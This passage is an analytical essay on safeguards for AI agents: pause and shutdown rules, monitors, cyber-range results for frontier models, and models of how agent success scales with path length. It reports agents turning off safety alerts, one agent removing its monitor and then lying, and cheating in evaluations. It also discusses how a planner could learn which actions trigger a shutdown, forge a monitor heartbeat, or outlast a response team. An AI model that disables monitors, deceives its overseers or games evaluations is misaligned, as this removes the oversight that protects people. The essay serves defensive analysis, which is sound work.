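OpenAI's rule makes a pause the expected result unless staff can show that the alert is false. Had such a rule applied on 27 June, when staff found the source of a genuine alert, they could not simply have let the run continue, provided that the alert counted as severe. OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause a run, isolate a system or approve a restart. A restart should be harder to authorise than a pause, and a second opinion would have been useful before tests resumed on 7 July.

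The 30-minute rule still gives a planner time to do a lot. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would remove that time, but it would be tolerable only if false alarms were rare or pauses caused little disruption.

### Automatic shutdown

Letting the monitor stop a run by itself removes most of the reaction time. OpenAI says its end goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems, and it is working on a way to end evaluations when the people it pages do not answer. In the five-step timeline, cutting the company's response time from 45 minutes to 1 minute would make step 4's alarm useful and raise the share of attempts caught in time from 72% to 97%.

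False alarms interrupt work. A ten-hour job with a check every 30 minutes goes through 20 checks. If each check wrongly stops the job 0.1% of the time, about 2% of jobs fail to finish. At 1%, about 18% fail. Long jobs are the most likely to be stopped, and they are often the ones people most want agents to do.

Freezing the agent and saving its state does less damage than deleting it, because staff can resume the job after a false alarm and still have the evidence after a real one. A monitor could also cut off network access at the first sign of trouble and stop the run only if a closer look confirms the problem. OpenAI's plan for tiered responses would allow this. However, cutting off the network does not help if the harm happens inside it.

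Automatic rules are also predictable. A planner that can observe which actions lead to a shutdown may learn to avoid them, and someone who wants to disrupt a company could trigger shutdowns of its legitimate agents. Keeping the exact triggers secret helps with both problems, but it burdens honest users in the same way as hiding the reason for a refusal.

The planner must also be unable to turn the monitor off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing coding tasks had weakened or turned off alerts from an internal monitoring system (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts*, 2026). The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied* describes voluntary practices that US agencies had published a few days earlier, including sending any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway. This puts detection outside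 the agent's workspace, at a step that many routes share.

Another precaution is to let an agent run only while it receives a signal that the monitor is working. Disabling the monitor then stops the agent, unless the agent can forge the signal. But an ordinary fault in the monitor also stops the agent, so a monitor that works 99.9% of the time would halt every agent that depends on it for about nine hours a year.

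## Whether safeguards can keep pace with more capable planners

The calculations so far treat the planner's reach as fixed, but the reach of AI models has been growing every few months. Some of the best public measurements come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models on cyber ranges (simulated computer networks for practising attacks).

One of these ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, became the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model completed 16. Mythos Preview couldn't finish Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, although it has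 only seven steps.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10. A defender who judged difficulty by the number of steps would therefore have ranked the two routes in the wrong order. The earlier version got stuck on ordinary office systems before reaching the unusual part of Cooling Tower.

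The rise from 3 to 6 completions in ten attempts is weak evidence of progress by itself, because two versions that both succeed 45% of the time would differ by three or more completions in about a quarter of such comparisons. The completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence.

Neither range had active defenders watching the network, and models were not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. The models also started with access to the network. In the detection formula, d was zero, so the results show how long a route the models could complete when nobody was trying to stop them.

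### A network with stronger defences

AISI then built harder ranges, the hardest of which is Zero Energy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, Zero Energy took five months to build, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the network separates office, management and research systems, reserves a workstation for administrators, and signs or encrypts internal traffic. The goal is administrative control of the research systems, and the designers planted no route to it.

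On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved the range in every completed run. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it.

| Range | Model | Runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
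| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The models ran without the cyber safeguards used in their public versions. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system responded to alerts. AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects login credentials because it didn't work well in the simulation. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, but didn't give them a login. The error shows how easily designers can overlook a route, because it occurred even though a security company had helped build the network and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)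 had helped review it.

Peter Haigh of the NCSC cautioned that the results don't prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

The running times suggest how long a security team would have had to intervene. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes. In July, OpenAI had needed about five and a half hours after an alert to stop its first runs. If an alert had come at the start of each GPT-6.2 Astra run, a team that took as long would have stopped the median run almost ten hours before it finished, but would have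 been about 12 minutes too late for the fastest.

Other tests also show rapid progress, with some limits. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, and that neither solved any in the hardest category. Irregular, a security company, did this work with OpenAI. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) reports that current systems complete a "non-trivial fraction" of the tasks in its eight ranges, which contain 156 internal machines and are open to other researchers.

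Cyber ranges can also include monitoring. A military scenario in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) has monitoring software on every endpoint of two simulated organisations. But success is measured by how many machines an agent takes over, which doesn't show whether a response team would have stopped the agent first.

### Time horizons and their limits

A range tests one goal on one network, so it's hard to derive a trend from it. The time horizon is more useful for this. It is the length of task, measured by how long the task takes people, that a model completes half the time. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) summarises the study that made the measure well known, in which Kwa and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit, gave models 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity, reasoning and machine learning. They found that the time horizon of the best models had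 doubled about every seven months.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 15 minutes at 80%. The two horizons grew almost equally fast, though.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon on its own cyber tasks was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any single model gave between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It calculates 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

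The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* argues that the latest models do not represent a sudden jump. It cites a largely accurate forecast from early 2025 that scores on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within a year. The forecast's accuracy is a reason to take trends seriously, but a test on which models already score 87% has little room to show a jump.

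AISI's own tests have a similar problem. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, so AISI can't tell from them how long a task would have to be before the model failed. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used estimates for the others.

Computing budgets also affect the figures. AISI limits each task to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, because without the limit the best models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. On its ranges it allows up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at that point. How far a planner gets therefore depends on how much someone is willing to spend on computing. According to a later AISI post, raising the limit also changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

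In July, AISI reported finding cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Cheating may make a model look more skilled at the intended task than it is. That is little reassurance to defenders, because safeguards should prevent agents from taking unintended shortcuts to a goal.

Applying these horizons to a circumvention path also assumes that the path resembles the tasks used to measure them. The tasks in METR's 2025 study involved no interaction with other agents, and a program could score all of them. A real path may depend on an inattentive reviewer or a monitor's schedule, which expert hours don't capture very well.

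### A half-life for AI agents

A horizon gives the success rate at one length of task, but a defender needs to know how quickly success falls off on longer paths. Ord proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a human would take over the task. The agent's 50% horizon is then like the half-life of a radioactive substance. If L is the length of the path and H is the horizon,

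chance of success = (1/2)^(L/H)

Doubling the length of a task squares an agent's chance of completing it. An agent with a 50% chance of completing a day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

On this model, a planner succeeds about 0.1% of the time on a path ten times as long as its horizon, but 1,000 independent attempts have a 62% chance of at least one success. If the horizon doubles twice, the same path is only 2.5 horizons long. A single attempt then succeeds 18% of the time, and five attempts are enough for a 62% chance of at least one success.

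Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as the more complicated one METR had used. It predicts that an 80% horizon will be about a third as long as a 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured ratio was a quarter, which is within the margin of error. The curve would also make sense if long tasks consist of many smaller ones, where failing any one means failing the whole task, and if agents are bad at recovering from mistakes.

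The human data fitted a constant failure rate less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant rate predicts about 6% success at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people may be better at correcting mistakes, or that the figures mix people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluded that his original hypothesis was probably wrong for AI agents as well. Gus Hamilton had reanalysed METR's data using a curve with one more parameter, k:

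chance of success = (1/2)^((L/H)ᵏ)

When k is 1, this is the constant model. When k is below 1, an agent becomes less likely to fail as the task goes on. Hamilton estimated k at around 0.6 for the AI models, with every estimate below 1, and at 0.37 for humans.

| Path length ÷ horizon | Success, constant rate | Success, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 93% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 18% | 30% |
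| 5 | 3% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 1.5% |

The change means a long path offers less protection. At ten horizons, a planner needs about 15 attempts for a 62% chance of success, instead of 1,000. Keeping the chance of success on a single attempt to 0.1% requires a path of about 46 horizons. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and may imply even less protection. If it passes through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two measured horizons, it gives about a 9% chance of success per attempt at ten horizons. All these figures for long paths extrapolate well beyond most of the data.

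Ord also points out that the failure rate could appear to decline even if it is constant within each task, because some tasks are easier than others of the same length. The agent fails early on the hard ones, so most of its long successes are on easy ones. This explanation wouldn't help a defender much, since a planner can choose among routes and would look for an easy one.

The assumption of independent attempts can fail in the defender's favour. A simple half-life model fits Zero Energy poorly, because GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. Astra would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so if its success rate were below 78%. Even with success rates of 78% for Astra and 10% for Sol, the half-life model would need Astra's horizon to be about nine times as long as Sol's. A more likely explanation is that the range required something Sol could hardly do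 at all. In that case, extra attempts would have helped Sol very little, and the protection would have disappeared suddenly when a more capable model arrived.

### How fast a path would have to grow

On either curve, the chance of success depends on the ratio of path length to horizon, so keeping the margin at the same number of hours isn't enough. Suppose a planner has a 2-hour horizon and the shortest path takes 20 hours, a margin of 18 hours at 50%. If the horizon grows to 16 hours and the defenders lengthen the path to 34 hours, the margin is still 18 hours, but on the constant model the chance of success has risen from 0.1% to 23%.

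To keep the ratio the same for t months, the path has to grow as fast as the horizon. If the horizon doubles every D months,

required length = present length × 2^(t/D)

The table applies this to a 20-hour path. The last column shows a team that adds another 20 hours of real length every quarter.

| Months from now | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 4.2 months | Team's actual path |
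|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 12 | 57 | 117 | 145 | 100 |
| 24 | 160 | 690 | 1,050 | 180 |

If planners' horizons double every 8 months, the steady team keeps up for two years. By the end of the third year, the shortest route around the safeguards needs to be about 450 hours long, but the team has lengthened it to only 260. If horizons double every 4.7 months, the team falls behind within the first year.

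These figures are only an illustration. AISI warns that its fitted curve is not a prediction, and a trend measured on undefended tasks may not hold for defended ones. Progress could slow or speed up, and the shape of the success curve could change.

The same formula gives the time that a single improvement buys:

months gained = D × log₂(new length / old length)

Lengthening a path from 20 to 200 hours gains about 27 months if D is 8 months, and about 16 months if D is 4.7 months. Adding another 180 hours would then gain only 7 or 4 months, respectively, because the path's length would less than double.

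### Friction and hard barriers

In April 2026, Anthropic distinguished safeguards that work through friction from those that form hard barriers. Friction makes an attack slow, tedious or expensive, so it weakens as planners become faster, cheaper and more patient. A hard barrier blocks a route unless the planner has something it can't get through effort alone, such as a secret key. A safeguard designed as a hard barrier can also work as friction if it has a flaw that a skilled planner could find.

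Recent attacks suggest that friction is already decreasing. O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has seen a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. None of the flaws they used were new, but attackers could work more quickly and persistently, at low cost. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* previewed a speech in which Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a vast scale. Many of those weaknesses had presumably survived because nobody had found it worthwhile to search for them.

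Barriers also differ in how their costs grow for each side.

| Barrier | What more of it costs the defender | What it costs the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Tedious steps | Time on every legitimate use | A little computing, perhaps only once |
| Human approval | A reviewer's attention for every request | Waiting, and the risk of refusal |
| Cryptographic keys | Almost nothing per extra bit | Twice as many guesses per extra bit |
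| Formally verified components | Expert work that grows with the code | Finding another route |
| Absent connections | Whatever the connection was useful for | Finding another route, if there is one |

Tedious steps have the worst ratio of attacker delay to staff time. A one-minute form that staff fill in 10,000 times a year takes 167 hours of their work, but it delays an attacker who needs to fill it in once by only a minute. A few hours of tedious steps would also add little expense for a planner with GPT-6.2 Astra's running costs, about $11 per hour on Zero Energy.

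An agent that works a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for a human reviewer to approve or reject its requests. But that review may provide little protection. In the earlier experiment, people rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and a more capable planner can probably make its requests look more ordinary.

Lengthening a cryptographic key can easily keep up with growth in computing power. Six more bits multiply the number of guesses needed by 64, which would more than offset two years of progress if a planner's guessing speed doubled every 4.7 months. But guessing is seldom the shortest route, so a planner would try to steal the key or persuade someone who holds it to use it.

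Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. If the proof is correct and its assumptions hold, no planner, however capable, can find a flaw of the kind the proof rules out. The proof doesn't cover mistakes in the specification, and it may rely on the hardware working as described. Engineers also have to redo part of the proof when they change the program. Verification is therefore most practical for small components that guard something important, such as the privileged monitor in OpenSSH.

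It is hard to confirm that a connection is really absent. The models in Zero Energy could reach internal services that AISI had meant to block, and OpenAI's sandboxes had an indirect path to the internet. Regular automatic tests that try the forbidden connection would catch some of these mistakes before a planner does.

Many routes can't be removed because an organisation needs them. ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'* reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the NCSC's annual report began through public-facing applications, phishing, remote services or misuse of valid accounts. Customers need the applications, and staff need email, accounts and often remote access. Haigh advises taking internet access away from services that don't need it, but the routes through services that do need it would remain.

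### Models that find and close routes

Defenders can use capable models as well. AISI describes a two-week sprint in which its staff used several leading models to look for configuration mistakes in a test version of its own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems. AISI's account shows that models can shorten the search for unknown routes around safeguards, but it doesn't measure how many they missed.

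OpenAI says that models with advanced cyber skills should help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers do. Whether they can do so depends heavily on repair. Suppose that defenders take a days on average to find a particular flaw, attackers take b days, and defenders need f days to fix it once they have found it. If each side is equally likely to find the flaw on any given day until it does,

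chance that attackers find it before the fix = 1 − (b / (a + b)) × e^(−f/b)

If attackers and defenders each take an average of 30 days to find a flaw, and repairs take 20 days, attackers find the flaw before it is repaired 74% of the time. If better models make both sides ten times faster at finding flaws but repairs still take 20 days, the figure rises above 99.9%. Cutting repair time to 2 days brings it back to 74%. So a model that speeds up both sides' searches equally favors attackers, unless repairs speed up as much.

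The NCSC now tells organisations to address vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. This is hard to do safely because engineers have to check that a fix doesn't break anything, and some systems can't shut down for the installation. There may be no fix for old equipment, and Haigh recommends taking legacy systems offline if nobody can scan, patch or monitor them effectively.

Finding more flaws doesn't help if nobody has time to fix them. A team that can repair 20 flaws a week and starts receiving reports of 40 will have a backlog of 240 after 12 weeks. Models may be able to write many of the repairs, but somebody still has to review them.

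Defenders do better if they get access to capable models first. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares closed models with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's monitoring. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

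If only defenders have a new model for the first 120 days, and they need 30 days on average to find a flaw and 20 to fix it, they can fix about 96% of the flaws present at the start. This assumes there are enough engineers to make all the repairs and no attacker finds the flaws by other means. Programmers will also add new flaws during those months.

Models are less reliable at running a defence alone. SecurityBrief US reports that in a test by the security company Simbian, current leading models fell well short of acting as stand-alone defenders. Simbian has a commercial interest in this market, so its findings need independent confirmation. To close a route, someone usually has to know which legitimate work depends on it, as well as find it.

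### What added length is worth

The case against relying on longer paths is that defenders usually add safeguards one at a time, and honest users will tolerate only so much delay, while planners' horizons have been doubling. If the doubling continues, a planner will eventually be able to complete any path that requires only effort. More capable planners also find routes missing from the defender's model, as they did in Zero Energy.

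Even with detection, a long route won't necessarily stop a more capable planner. In the earlier example, the number of steps needed rose from 75 to 805 as the planner's success rate per try rose from 90% to 99%. Runs also finish sooner as models improve, and once one planner shares a route, others don't have to find it.

This argument seems right about friction as a permanent defence. It applies less to absent connections, sound proofs and keys the planner cannot obtain. It also assumes that defenders don't improve the system while planning horizons grow. If they use the months gained from a longer path to repair flaws or replace friction with hard barriers, the system may be stronger by the time planners can complete the old path.

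Lengthening the path can also widen the relative gap in success rates between stronger and weaker planners. If horizons double every 4.7 months, an open-weight model that trails the leading model by four to seven months has a horizon about 36% to 55% as long. On a path that the leading model completes half the time, the open-weight model succeeds 14% to 29% of the time under the constant-hazard model. If the path is five times as long, the leading model succeeds 3% of the time and the open-weight model at most 0.2%. With k at 0.6, the relative gap on the longer path is smaller, with success rates of 16% for the leading model and 3% to 7% for the open-weight model.

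The separation matters because a company that runs a closed model can monitor it, limit its use or withdraw it, while nobody can recall an open model. But the separation doesn't protect a company from its own most capable agents, which were the planners in the Hugging Face incident. For those agents, the time a run takes matters more. The median Zero Energy run lasted over 15 hours, more than ten times the 90 minutes that OpenAI's planned checks and responses could take at most. AISI has not yet published a test in which a response team tries to intervene during those hours.
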